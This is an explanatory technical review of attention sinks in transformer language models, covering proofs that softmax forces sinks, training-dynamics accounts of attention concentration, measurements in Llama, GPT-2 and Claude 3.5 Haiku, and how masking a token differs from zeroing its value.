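The one-layer theorem covers a model with a single softmax head, no residual stream and no MLP. For any attention level below 100 percent, such as 99 percent, and any probability below 1, there is an error threshold $\eta > 0$. Every model whose worst error is at most $\eta$ puts at least the chosen level of attention on the opening token, at every position except the trigger, with at least the chosen probability.

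The proof is by contradiction. Let $V = W_O W_V$, so that $Vx$ is what a token $x$ contributes to the output per unit of attention.

1. At the first position, the head can see only the opening token and gives it a weight of one. The output must be zero to within $\eta$, so the opening token's value has a length of at most $\eta$.
2. Now let one ordinary token $x$ follow the opening token. The output must again be close to zero and the opening token contributes almost nothing, so the weight of $x$ times its value has a length of at most $2\eta$. With another ordinary token after $x$, the same reasoning limits what the new token can copy from $x$ to $4\eta$.
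3. Adding more tokens to a softmax can only lower the weights of those already there. The limits therefore hold in longer sequences too.
4. Suppose that the head often fails to put nearly all of its attention on the opening token. Then some ordinary token often has a weight of at least some fixed $\gamma$, and its value can have a length of at most $4\eta/\gamma$. As the error shrinks, the values of a whole region of possible tokens shrink to nothing.
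5. Because the content is random, that region must contain two tokens that agree on every number but one and differ on that one by at least a fixed amount.
6. Place each of these two tokens between the opening token and a trigger. The correct outputs at the trigger differ by half the difference between the tokens. But the head copies almost nothing from either of them, so both of its outputs are nearly a multiple of the trigger's value.

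The last step accounts for competition. A token whose value is zero still takes attention away from the trigger, but this changes only the length of the trigger's contribution, so the two outputs stay on nearly the same line. The content includes at least two random numbers, and one of them can always be chosen so that the correct outputs differ in a direction away from that line. The head's error therefore cannot shrink to zero, which contradicts the assumption.

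Positions after the trigger need a further argument because the head can now attend to the trigger. When the trigger comes straight after the opening token, the correct output is the trigger itself, so the trigger's value cannot be small. A head that must output zero at later positions therefore has to give the trigger almost no attention. Ran-Milo then moves the trigger to the end of the sequence. Removing it from among the earlier tokens can only raise the remaining tokens' weights, so any attention on ordinary tokens would still be there, which the argument for positions before the trigger has already ruled out.

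The proof relies on two properties of softmax, not on the exponential function itself. The weights sum to at least some positive constant, and adding another key never raises the weight of an existing token. Any other attention rule with these properties would also force a sink on this task, including one whose weights always summed to a half.

### What happens without the fixed total

Ran-Milo also proves that a head can solve the task with zero error and no sink if its weights need not sum to a fixed total. The proof uses ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with zero and, in this version, divides each result by the number of visible tokens other than the opening one. The construction sets a score to 1 if the attending token is the trigger and the key is any token but the opening one, and to 0 otherwise. At the trigger, the head gives equal weight to every visible token but the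 opening one and outputs their average. At every other position, all the weights are zero, so the output is zero.

ReLU attention with this division satisfies one of the proof's two conditions, because an extra token increases the divisor and so lowers the other weights. It fails the other condition, that the weights sum to at least a positive constant. For this task, then, the sink comes from the requirement that the head always attend somewhere. The division is a small change made to suit the task, since unscaled ReLU attention sums values instead of averaging them. Ran-Milo notes that having the ReLU model compute a sum instead would give an equivalent result.

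The experiments agree with the theorems. Ran-Milo trained small models on sequences of 16 tokens, with 16 numbers per token, until the largest error in a batch fell below 0.01. With one softmax head, the opening token got nearly all the attention at every position except the trigger, averaged over 1,000 test sequences with little variation between them. With ReLU in place of softmax and all else equal, the model was about as accurate and put almost no attention on the opening token. The theorem guarantees a sink only when the error is small enough, and does not specify how small. In the experiment, a sink appeared at an error that ordinary training reaches.

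### How much the proof covers

The conclusion is weaker for models with several layers. If the trigger is at the third position or later, then with high probability at least one layer has a sink at one or more positions that are neither the opening token nor the trigger. The theorem does not identify the layer.

The proof requires a smaller error for deeper stacks. In a stack of attention layers without a residual stream, the final output at each position is a weighted average of the original tokens, multiplied by all the layers' value matrices. At the second position, the second token's weight in that average is the product of the weights it gave itself in each layer. If no layer gives the first token more than 90 percent of the attention there, the second token keeps at least a tenth in each layer, or at least a ten-thousandth after four layers. This leads to a contradiction if the error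 is small enough, but the required error becomes about ten times smaller with each extra layer. For a stack as deep as a large language model's, it is so small that the proof doesn't apply to a model with a realistic error.

The models in both softmax theorems have one head per layer. With a second head, a one-layer model can do the task without a sink at the positions where the one-layer theorem requires one. Everywhere except the trigger, both heads spread their attention evenly over all the tokens but the opening one, and one head adds what the other subtracts, so their outputs cancel. At the trigger, the adding head still averages, but the subtracting head must contribute nothing, so it needs a sink there and puts all its attention on the opening token. The layer then outputs the average.

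Ran-Milo trained larger models with residual connections. In a softmax model with two layers of two heads, every head formed a strong sink. In a softmax model with four layers of four heads, one head in the last layer put almost no attention on the opening token, while others had clear sinks. ReLU models of either size formed no sinks. So training did not produce a cancelling arrangement in the smaller softmax model, although the algebra does not rule one out.

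Large language models have ways of doing nothing that the theorems' models lack. A residual stream carries each token's vector forward without attention, and MLPs and later heads can remove a head's unwanted contribution. Ordinary training also doesn't require any head to output exactly zero, whereas the constructed task requires this at most positions. The theorems show that a fixed total of attention is sufficient to cause sinks in a simple setting, but not that it is the cause of the sinks researchers have seen in commercial models.

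Ran-Milo expects the argument to extend to tasks in which a head must retrieve one marked token and ignore the rest, but leaves a full account of which tasks require sinks to later work. The paper also concludes that if a model needs a no-op, penalizing attention to the opening token may only lead it to create a substitute at another position or in another head.

### Concentration as a product of training

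Ran-Milo's theorems hold regardless of how a model got its weights. They don't explain why trained models have more sinks than the task requires, or why attention concentrates on one token when spreading it over several would work as well. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, look for an explanation in the training process.

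A simplified model of a head at one query position has only attention scores and values, all of which training can adjust freely. The output is the weighted average of the values. Training pushes the output in one fixed direction using the logistic loss, a standard classification loss that keeps falling as the output moves further in that direction. Many solutions would work; for example, the head could keep all its weights equal and let every value grow.

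Varre and colleagues analyse gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Write $z_i$ for a token's score and $a_i$ for its weight, as before, and $u_i$ for how far its value points in the target direction. Leaving out constant factors, training changes them at the rates

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = \gamma\, a_i, \qquad \frac{dz_i}{dt} = \gamma\, a_i (u_i - \bar{u}), \qquad \bar{u} = \sum_j a_j u_j$$

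where $\gamma$ is positive and shrinks as the loss falls. The expression for the score is the derivative of a head's output again, measured in the target direction. A token's score rises if its value is better than the head's current average and falls if it is worse. A token's value improves faster the more attention it gets.

Suppose two tokens each start with an attention weight of 0.5, and $u$ is 1.1 for one and 0.9 for the other. The average $u$ is 1.0, so the better token's score rises and the other's falls at the same rate. The better token then gets more attention, so its value improves faster, which raises its score further. Varre and colleagues compare this to replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary theory in which types with above-average fitness spread at the expense of the rest.

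They prove that if the scores start equal and the values do not, the ranking of the tokens never changes and the gaps between their values keep widening. In the limit, the token that started with the best value gets all the attention. The loss also falls to zero, so the head reaches a correct solution, but always the most concentrated one. Approaching this limit can take a long time, however, because the guaranteed rate of concentration depends on a quantity that grows only with the logarithm of training time.

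How far attention concentrates depends on the training objective. If the output has to match a particular vector instead of moving ever further in one direction, the error shrinks so quickly that concentration stops partway. Attention concentrates more when the problem takes longer to fit. Competition between weights also matters. When Varre and colleagues applied a sigmoid or a ReLU to each score separately, they did not see the same concentration, because no average then links the tokens. If each weight is a score divided by the sum of the scores, the weights typically don't concentrate fully, but they can if the scores are squared first.

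In a real transformer, scores and values cannot change independently, because both come from matrices that the head applies to every token in every text. The proofs also assume that the gradient always points in the target direction, which need not be true in practice. Concentration still occurred in some simulations where that assumption failed, but the proofs do not cover those cases.

### Testing the two explanations

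Varre and colleagues argue that the same process can create attention sinks. If every query position needs the same output, every row of weights converges on the same token, the one whose initial value was best. This explains why one token could collect attention from many positions, but not why it is so often the first token in the text. In the proof, the token that collects the attention is numbered 0 only because the tokens are numbered in order of their initial values.

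They then trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 13 tokens, in which a stretch of random tokens is followed by a token that matches one of them. The model has to predict the token that came after the earlier match. At the random positions there is nothing to predict, so the best output is the same at all of them. They counted a head as a sink head if, at those positions, it put more than 90 percent of its attention on the first token. Attention rules with positive weights that sum to one consistently produced a higher share of sink heads than rules without that constraint. A comparison of two existing 7-billion-parameter language models, one with softmax and one with sigmoid attention, also found more concentrated attention in the softmax model.

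A variation on this experiment helps separate the two explanations. The model was penalized only for errors on the final token, so training did not reward steady predictions at the random positions. Almost no sinks formed under any attention rule, including softmax. Softmax and gradient descent were present in both versions, so they cannot be sufficient for a sink on the first token. Sinks also seem to require training that rewards the head for contributing little at some positions, as Ran-Milo's account would predict. But the count includes only attention to the first token, and heads may still have concentrated on other tokens in this version.

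The two accounts are therefore largely complementary. The need for a no-op explains why a head attends to a token it copies nothing from, and training dynamics may explain why it puts so much of its attention on one such token instead of spreading it over several.

Concentrated attention also affects which token counts as the cause of an answer. In another experiment, Varre and colleagues divided a vocabulary into separate groups and trained small transformers to identify which group a sequence came from. Every token in a sequence came from the same group, so any one of them was enough to give the right answer. The researchers then took two sequences from different groups and swapped only the token with the most attention in each. In softmax models with one layer and one head, this easily reversed the prediction, even though every other token still came from the original group. The effect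 gradually faded as they added heads and layers, because different heads concentrated on different tokens.

Masking the same token should instead leave the prediction unchanged, because the attention it received would pass to the other tokens, which belong to the same group and support the same answer. A researcher would therefore conclude from deleting the token that the model did not depend on it, but from replacing it that the model depended on little else.

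## Observation of trained heads

Researchers decide what a head has to do in a constructed task, but not in a large language model. They therefore observe where a large model's heads attend on ordinary text, then decompose the attention scores to find out why.

### How common sinks are

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, count a head as a sink head if its average attention weight on the first token across query positions exceeds a chosen threshold. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, set the threshold at 0.8 and ran 170 prompts through three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1.

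| Model | Layers | Heads | Sink heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78% |

On a typical prompt, almost 80 percent of the attention in the largest model goes to the opening token.

These percentages depend on how one counts. Gu and colleagues found that the share of sink heads tends to fall as the text gets longer, especially with a strict threshold, as expected when more tokens enter the softmax sum. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey by Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), repeats a much higher figure from earlier work, that in Llama and other widely used models the first token often gets the largest weight in 98 percent of heads. But the largest weight can be small. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a head could give the first token 5 percent of its attention and every other token less. Su and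 colleagues also argue that a sink must contribute little information as well as receive a high weight, and counts based only on attention weights cannot check this.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) applied a looser criterion to three models with about a billion active parameters each: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Roughly speaking, a head qualified if it gave the first token at least 30 times an even share of its attention and favoured no other kind of target more strongly. The test sequences had 256 random tokens, so the threshold was about a tenth of the head's attention. In the fully trained models, between 52 and 81 percent of heads qualified.

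Xu also looked at checkpoints, copies of the models saved during training. In OLMo 1B, the share of first-token heads jumped from 7 to 70 percent between two neighbouring checkpoints. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, had formed after about a tenth as much training text. The first sinks appeared in the middle layers, and no head in the first two layers qualified as one at any checkpoint of any model. Xu calls this absence a property of the architecture, but not all models share it. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends to the opening token by default.

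The number of sinks also depends on the length of the training texts. Barbero and colleagues trained small models of about 120 million parameters and found almost no sinks with training texts of 128 tokens, and many more with longer texts. They conclude that sinks keep the vectors at different positions from blending together, which is a greater danger in long texts and deep models. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 billion parameters and found that leaving the first 1,023 positions of each text out of the training objective lowered the share of sink heads from 46 to 13 percent. Leaving out about twice as many lowered it to 1.2 percent. This is hard to reconcile with Barbero and colleagues' explanation, because if long texts made sinks necessary, these models should have had many of them. Sun and colleagues suggest instead that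 a sink lets a head ignore distant text when only nearby words help with the prediction.

### Heads that switch between copying and idling

A head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the opening token. Barbero and colleagues found that the opening token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest. The head therefore adds very little to the residual stream by default and much more after an apostrophe. Barbero and colleagues compare it to an if-else statement, and Ran-Milo's constructed task imitates heads like this one.

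The head is in the first layer, so no earlier layer has moved information between positions. The query at a token therefore depends only on that token and its position, not on whether an apostrophe came before it. For the same token in the same position, the opening token gets the same score with or without the apostrophe. The head's attention switches away from the opening token only because the apostrophe adds a higher score to the softmax sum.

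Other heads switch between active and dormant depending on the kind of text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) reports an early example in Llama 2-7B. Head 25 in layer 16 is active on computer code from GitHub but dormant on Wikipedia articles, meaning that it behaves as an attention sink. Testing it only on Wikipedia might have led a researcher to conclude that the model could do without it. The cause of this switch is harder to identify, because by layer 16 the queries and keys contain information from the surrounding text. Code might raise the scores of other tokens or lower the score of the first one, and either would make the head look active.

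### How GPT-2 builds its sink

Gemma's apostrophe head needs an opening token with a dependable score. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces where such a score comes from in the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters).

Heads in GPT-2 add a fixed vector, called a bias, to every query and every key. With these biases, written $b_Q$ and $b_K$, the score is the product of two sums and has four terms:

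$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) + (W_Q x_i)\cdot b_K + b_Q\cdot(W_K x_j) + b_Q\cdot b_K$$

The terms that contain $b_K$ are the same for every key position, so they cancel in the softmax. The remaining terms are $(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)$, which depends on both tokens, and $b_Q\cdot(W_K x_j)$, which depends only on the token that receives attention. The second term raises that token's score by the same amount whichever token is attending. In layers 4 to 11, it is systematically much larger for the first position than for the others.

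GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding. The first layer's MLP turns the vector for the first position into one with extreme values in three coordinates, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. In almost all layers, the query biases and key matrices together give their largest weights to those three coordinates, so their product with this vector is large.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each part on 300 texts, a mix of ordinary language, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. They measured the average attention weight that the first position received from tokens in the second half of the text. If attention were spread evenly, this average would be 0.034.

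| Change to the model | Average weight of the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Skip all MLPs | 0.283 |
| Zero the three matching columns of the key matrices | 0.367 |
| Zero three random columns instead | 0.563 |
| Give position 1 the positional vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Swap the MLP-processed positional signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
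| Make the same swap with the unprocessed positional vectors | 0.557 |
| Zero the first token's embedding | 0.561 |

The sink depends on the position, not the word there, since erasing the word changes almost nothing. Barbero and colleagues found something similar in the small models they trained. When training texts had no fixed opening marker, about 65 percent of heads used whichever token came first as a sink. When a marker always came first, the share was 91 percent, and leaving the marker out after training removed the sinks and badly damaged the predictions.

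Zeroing the query biases in GPT-2 more than halves the attention weight on the first position, the sink, but leaves it at seven times an even share. Something else must also contribute, as Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge. Separately removing the biases, the MLPs and the matching columns lowers the weight by 0.312, 0.280 and 0.196 respectively. These drops add up to more than the sink's whole weight, so the effects overlap. This makes sense if the parts multiply one another, because removing any one of them then weakens the contribution of the rest.

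Ran-Milo and colleagues call each component "individually dispensable" in the sense that other models form sinks without it. Many models have no query biases, and sinks also appear in transformers without MLPs or without positional vectors. Removing any one of the components from GPT-2 still weakens its sink. Training seems able to build a sink from whatever parts are available, so an explanation of the sink in one model may not carry over to another, even if the attention patterns look the same.

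### Whether sinks need very large activations

The extreme coordinates in GPT-2 are an example of massive activations, entries in the residual stream that can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Massive activations usually occur at the tokens that act as sinks, and researchers disagree about whether sinks depend on them.

Sun and colleagues explain how massive activations lead tokens to attract attention in the Llama and Qwen models. One or two early layers produce these very large values at the first token, for more than 98 percent of the vocabulary. Before each attention layer, the model rescales every token's vector to a standard length. The few enormous entries dominate the rescaled vector, so all tokens with massive activations end up with almost the same one. Their keys are therefore nearly identical in every text, and a head with nothing else to attend to can reliably attend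 to them. The keys don't have to be long to attract attention. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys are shorter than other tokens' keys but point in nearly the same direction as the queries.

Barbero and colleagues read the earlier research as implying that large activations help to create sinks, and the GPT-2 results support this for one model. Sun and colleagues tested whether sinks require large activations by training Llama-style models from scratch with different settings. Perplexity in the table measures prediction error, so lower is better.

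| Training setup | Perplexity | Sink heads | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra rescaling after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra rescaling after each block, and input rescaling only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Rescaling replaced by a function applied to each entry separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Standard, trained only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

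Three of these models had far smaller activations than the standard one and about as many sinks or more. The model trained only on later positions had activations ten times larger and far fewer sinks. So massive activations are neither necessary for sinks nor enough to make them common. These results are compatible with the GPT-2 study, in which zeroing the columns that read the extreme coordinates cut the first position's weight by a third. Sun and colleagues accept that ordinary pretrained models use massive activations to build their sinks, but their experiments show that a model can also build them in other ways.

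### Splitting a score into feature pairs

The bias term in GPT-2 explains a preference that a head has in every text, but not why the head attends to one particular word. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described why models attend where they do as the biggest remaining question in their work. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) offered a partial answer in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

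Their method starts from features, directions in the residual stream that become active on recognisable kinds of content, such as first names or correct answers. A separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns these directions from the model's internal vectors. It approximates each vector as a sum of a small number of features, each multiplied by how active it is. For the query position $i$ and the key position $j$,

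$$x_i = \sum_m f_m d_m + r_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_n g_n d_n + r_j$$

where $d_m$ is the direction of feature $m$, $f_m$ and $g_n$ are the activations at the two positions, and $r$ collects a constant term and whatever the autoencoder misses.

The score before softmax is a product of the two vectors, with a matrix between them that combines $W_Q$ and $W_K$:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$$

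Substituting the sums and multiplying out turns the score into a long list of numbers that add up to it:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_m \sum_n f_m\, g_n \,(d_m^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_n) + \text{terms containing } r$$

Each pair of features, one at the attending token and one at the token that may receive attention, contributes to the attention score. If the query feature has activation 2, the key feature has activation 3 and the query-key matrix entry for the pair is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The researchers sort these contributions by size and read the feature labels for the largest ones. Many recent models also build position into the queries and keys, which affects the scores without appearing in the residual stream.

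In one multiple-choice example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to pick the year the Second World War ended from 1776 (A), 1945 (B) and 1865 (C). It answers B. An earlier method, which froze the attention pattern, could show that information about "B" had come from the token "B", but not why the heads attended to that option.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result of splitting the attention score into query–key pairs. The main pair joins a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question to a key feature for a correct answer. The head then copies the label of the option it attends to. The constant part of the query also interacts with the correct-answer feature, so these heads favour correct answers in general, and more strongly when the text calls for a choice. Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening the correct-answer feature on the tokens of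 option B and, in further runs, adding it to those of A or C. They report that the results supported their account. They traced the correct-answer feature back to features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but could go no further because of the parts that the autoencoder had missed.

A pair of features can also lower an attention score. The same model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others when they do not. The yellow and banana features together raise the score in the matching heads and lower it in the mismatching heads, while the red and banana features do the reverse. When Kamath and colleagues weakened a yellow feature and strengthened a red one at the colour token, attention to "banana" fell in the matching heads and rose in the mismatching heads, and the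 answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

Luger and colleagues later examined the multiple-choice head on a wide range of text, and none of the examples on which it was most active was a multiple-choice question. They think the head does something more general, finding content that earlier layers have marked as relevant and copying it. The original description was correct for the prompt studied but too narrow as a general account of the head.

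### Why a score does not explain a weight

Kamath and colleagues point out a limit of their method. It explains attention scores, but the attention pattern also depends on competition between the scores at different positions. Explaining why a head attended to one token may therefore require explaining why it did not attend to the others. The method lists the feature pairs at every position, including the negative ones, but it cannot automatically identify which inhibitory effects matter, so someone has to look for them by hand.

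Suppose three heads compare the options A, B and C, and these are the scores:

| | A | B | C | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Head 2 | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0.91 |
| Head 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 0.91 |

In head 1, a list of feature pairs for B would show a pair that adds 3 points, which is the right explanation. In head 2, the list for B could be empty, because the pairs that matter lower the scores at A and C. In head 3, suppose a pair for "answer option" adds 5 points at all three positions, and a pair for "correct answer" adds 3 more at B. The list for B would then put the "answer option" pair first, although that pair doesn't affect how attention is divided among the three options, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the weights unchanged.

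The largest entry in the list for a token may therefore have nothing to do with why the token won, which is a bigger problem than the missing detail about the competitors.

### A head that avoids members of the same set

Luger and colleagues found a real head that works somewhat like head 2. They used *HeadVis*, a tool for browsing attention heads, to examine a head in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends mostly between the names of places, people and sports teams. Its attention pattern looked odd at first because "Knicks" attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd, but "Nets", the team he is most associated with, did not.

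They then wrote sentences with one item that did not belong. "Madrid" attended to Lionel Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, instead of Luka Modrić, who did. To test the pattern systematically, they generated 185 sentences that each say five cities are in the same country, although one is foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

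The head's query and key matrices may explain this, because they reverse the similarity between countries and their own cities. Luger and colleagues computed the head's query for each country and its key for each city, subtracted the averages, and measured the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. A country's query had a mean similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of cities in other countries. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities have a similarity of +0.17.

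The foreign city gains attention because the other cities have lower scores. If the four domestic cities each had a score of −2, the foreign city had a score of 0, and the head could attend only to these five, the foreign city would get a weight of 0.65. If all five were foreign and had scores of 0, each would get 0.20. The original foreign city's score and its relationship to the country are the same in both cases.

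This explanation is incomplete because subtracting the averages removes whatever all the countries' queries or all the cities' keys have in common. The head attends to places much more than to other words, so a shared component may raise the scores of all cities. The suppression may then determine which cities the head attends to by lowering the scores of the country's own.

In an ordinary text about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory", from "Ivory Coast", attended with a weight of 0.87 to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and had written features for Zambia at the position of "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight dropped to 0.08, as expected from suppression of the same set. But the median across the other 51 African countries was only 0.27, so the absence of suppression cannot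 fully explain the original 0.87. The largest feature pair behind that weight, which joined Ivory Coast to Zambia, also raised the score.

Luger and colleagues say they only partly understand this head. Many of its examples in ordinary text do not fit the pattern, and some are not about places. They have analyzed only single pairs of tokens, so they would have missed any rule that works through competition between keys. They would like to know how often heads use softmax to attend to one kind of token if it is present and to another if it is not. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B does this, as did the heads in the toy model that ranked its four signals.

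### Sought or left over

An attention weight cannot show whether a head scored a token high or scored the others low. Heads 1 and 2 in the example above give B the same weight, so their attention patterns look identical. But if the text also has an opening token, and both heads give it a score of 2, Head 1 gives B a weight of 0.68, whereas Head 2 gives B only 0.12 and the opening token 0.87.

Nearly every text has an opening token, which an observer can use as a reference point if its score stays the same. The ratio of two attention weights depends only on the difference between their scores, so comparing each token's weight with the opening token's shows how far its score is above or below that baseline. In the first layer of Gemma 7B, the opening token's score is fixed for a given attending token at a given position. In later layers, the query can change with the text, and the opening token's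 score can change with it. A token's weight can then rise relative to the opening token's without any change in its own score.

The 98 percent figure for the head in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows only which of the cities received more attention. It would be the same whether the foreign city received most of the head's attention or a small part of it. If the head specifically attends to foreign cities, it should still attend strongly to one in a sentence with no domestic cities, whereas if the foreign city only received leftover attention, the amount should depend on the other tokens in that sentence.

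## Masking a token compared with zeroing its value

Researchers can mask a token or zero its value to find out what it causes. Masking shows what the head would have written if the token had not been available, while zeroing the value shows how much of what the head did write came from that token. The two results can differ greatly, especially for attention sinks.

### Erasing a weight and sharing out the rest

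Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether the inputs with the most attention matter most to a model's decision. Their models were text classifiers, not transformers. In each, a final attention layer averages the vectors for a document's sentences or words, and a linear layer then picks a label, such as a question's topic or a review's star rating.

They set one attention weight to zero, divided the others by their new sum, and ran the last layer again. This gives exactly the weights that masking gives. They rescaled the weights because the document's vector would otherwise shrink towards zero in a way the model never encountered in training, and the model's answer might then be poor evidence of its normal behaviour.

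In their main tests, 84 to 90 percent of documents kept the same label both when the researchers erased the sentence with the most attention and when they erased a random one. This surprised them because these models usually attended to ten or fewer sentences. They suggest that several sentences in a document often support the same label, in which case the erased sentence's attention shifts to others that also support it.

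They also erased items one after another until the label changed. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder (a component that lets neighbouring words influence each other's vectors), erasing items in order of a derivative changed the label with a smaller set than erasing them in order of attention weight for more than half of the test documents. This is unsurprising, because in the masking formula the effect of masking a token depends on both its weight and how far its value lies from the head's average.

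Sometimes even erasing all but one item did not change the label. Masking cannot remove the last item, because the weights have to sum to one, so Serrano and Smith replaced the layer's output with zeros in those cases. This ablates the whole layer instead of redistributing attention.

### When the two results agree

Suppose a token has attention weight $a_k$ at one query position of a head, and the head's output there is $o_{\text{zero}}$ after zeroing the token's value and $o_{\text{mask}}$ after masking the token. The output formulas for a single head give $o_{\text{mask}} = o_{\text{zero}}/(1-a_k)$, so both outputs point in the same direction, but the masked one is longer. A linear classifier without a constant term, applied to this output alone, would therefore pick the same label after either intervention. In a transformer, however, the output is added to a residual stream that already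 contains other vectors, so its length affects the direction of the sum. Each head also has its own factor, so the combined output of several heads can point in a different direction after masking than after zeroing.

Subtracting one output from the other gives

$$o_{\text{mask}} - o_{\text{zero}} = a_k\, o_{\text{mask}}$$

The difference between the two interventions is the freed attention multiplied by the average value of the tokens that receive it. The interventions therefore agree if the removed token had little attention, or if the tokens that receive its attention have values that are close to zero or cancel out. They differ most when the removed token had nearly all the attention and the tokens that receive it have large values.

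Value zeroing keeps the attention weights fixed only in the head where the experimenter applies it. Later layers compute their scores from the altered residual stream, so their attention can change unless the experimenter freezes it.

### A sink that does nothing

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, used both interventions to find out what sinks do. They distinguish a no-op sink, which lets a head add almost nothing, from a broadcast sink, which adds nearly the same vector at many positions. Both appear in an attention map as a bright column at one token.

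If a head really does nothing by attending to a sink, the sink's value must be small. Suppose the sink gets at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the attention, the head's output has a length of at most $\delta$, and no value is longer than $V$. Then

$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

If a sink receives 99 percent of a head's attention, the head's output is no longer than 0.01, and no value is longer than 8, then the sink's value can have a length of at most about 0.09. The other tokens share only 1 percent of the attention, so they cannot cancel a larger one. Zeroing the sink's value must therefore change the head's output very little. But zeroing the value of a token that gets almost no attention also changes the output very little, so this test alone cannot identify a no-op sink.

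To see the difference, Fesser and colleagues trained a small transformer block with one head and no MLP on sequences of 32 random vectors. At some tokens, the correct output was the token's own vector, so the head had to add nothing. At the others, it was zero, so the head had to write a vector that cancelled the token. The first position held the same token in every sequence and did not count towards the training error, which left the head free to use it as a sink.

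Tokens that needed no update gave the first token 99.29 percent of their attention on average. Tokens that needed an active update gave it 1.22 percent, less than the roughly 3 percent it would get if attention were spread evenly. The first token's value vector had an average length of 0.063, compared with 7.872 for ordinary tokens. The researchers then intervened on the trained model and measured its mean squared error and the typical size of the change in its output.

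| Intervention on the sink | Error on the task | Change where the head should do nothing | Change where the head should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0187 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero its value | 0.0187 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Use the sink's value from another sequence | 0.0187 | 0 | 0 |
| Use an ordinary token's value from another sequence | 0.5001 | 0.979 | 0.081 |
| Mask it | 0.1439 | 0.500 | 0.081 |

Zeroing the value had almost no effect, while masking made the error nearly eight times as large. Fesser and colleagues call masking "redirecting".

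The first token matters because it takes attention that would otherwise go to tokens with large values. At a query position that gives this token, the sink, 99.29 percent of its attention, masking it multiplies every other weight by about 140. A researcher who had only zeroed the token's value might have wrongly concluded that it does not matter, and one who had only masked it might have wrongly concluded that it carries important information.

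The fourth row shows that attention to the sink works normally. When the researchers gave the sink an ordinary value, the head passed it on and the error rose to 0.5. Masking raised the error less, probably because it makes the head average several random vectors, whose average tends to be shorter than any one of them.

The third row is less informative than it looks because the intervention replaced a vector with itself. The sink token is the same in every sequence, and with only one attention layer its value cannot depend on the rest of the sequence.

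A few of the tokens that needed an update probably gave the sink much more than the average 1.22 percent of their attention. If all of them had given it that share, inserting an ordinary value would have changed the outputs by only about 0.012, but the measured change in the last column was 0.081.

### A sink that broadcasts

In a second constructed task, the model had to add the same vector to every token in a sequence. That vector was a rotated copy of the source, the token with the largest component in a fixed direction, so the source's position varied between sequences. Fesser and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers, each with one head and an MLP. On average, tokens gave the source 92.90 percent of their attention in the first layer and 96.68 percent in the second. The researchers then intervened on one layer at a time.

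| Intervention | Error, first layer changed | Error, second layer changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Zero the source's value | 4.365 | 3.073 |
| Mask the source | 0.589 | 2.269 |
| Zero another token's value | 0.055 | 0.049 |

Here zeroing the value did more damage than masking the token in both layers, the reverse of the result on the no-op task. The other tokens now depend on the source's value.

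A further test suggests that the second layer does most of the broadcasting, although the first column alone would suggest the first layer. Fesser and colleagues replaced the source's value with the source's value from another sequence and measured the error against the answer that the other source would have produced. In the second layer, this replacement lowered the error from 1.914 to 0.230, whereas inserting an ordinary token's value from the other sequence raised it to 2.123. In the first layer, replacing the source's value lowered the error only to 1.868.

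So the first layer's value is necessary in this model, but it does not directly carry the vector that reaches the output. Fesser and colleagues treat both zeroing a value and masking a token as tests of whether something is necessary, because zeroing a value can destroy other information that later parts use, and masking a dominant token can disrupt other computations.

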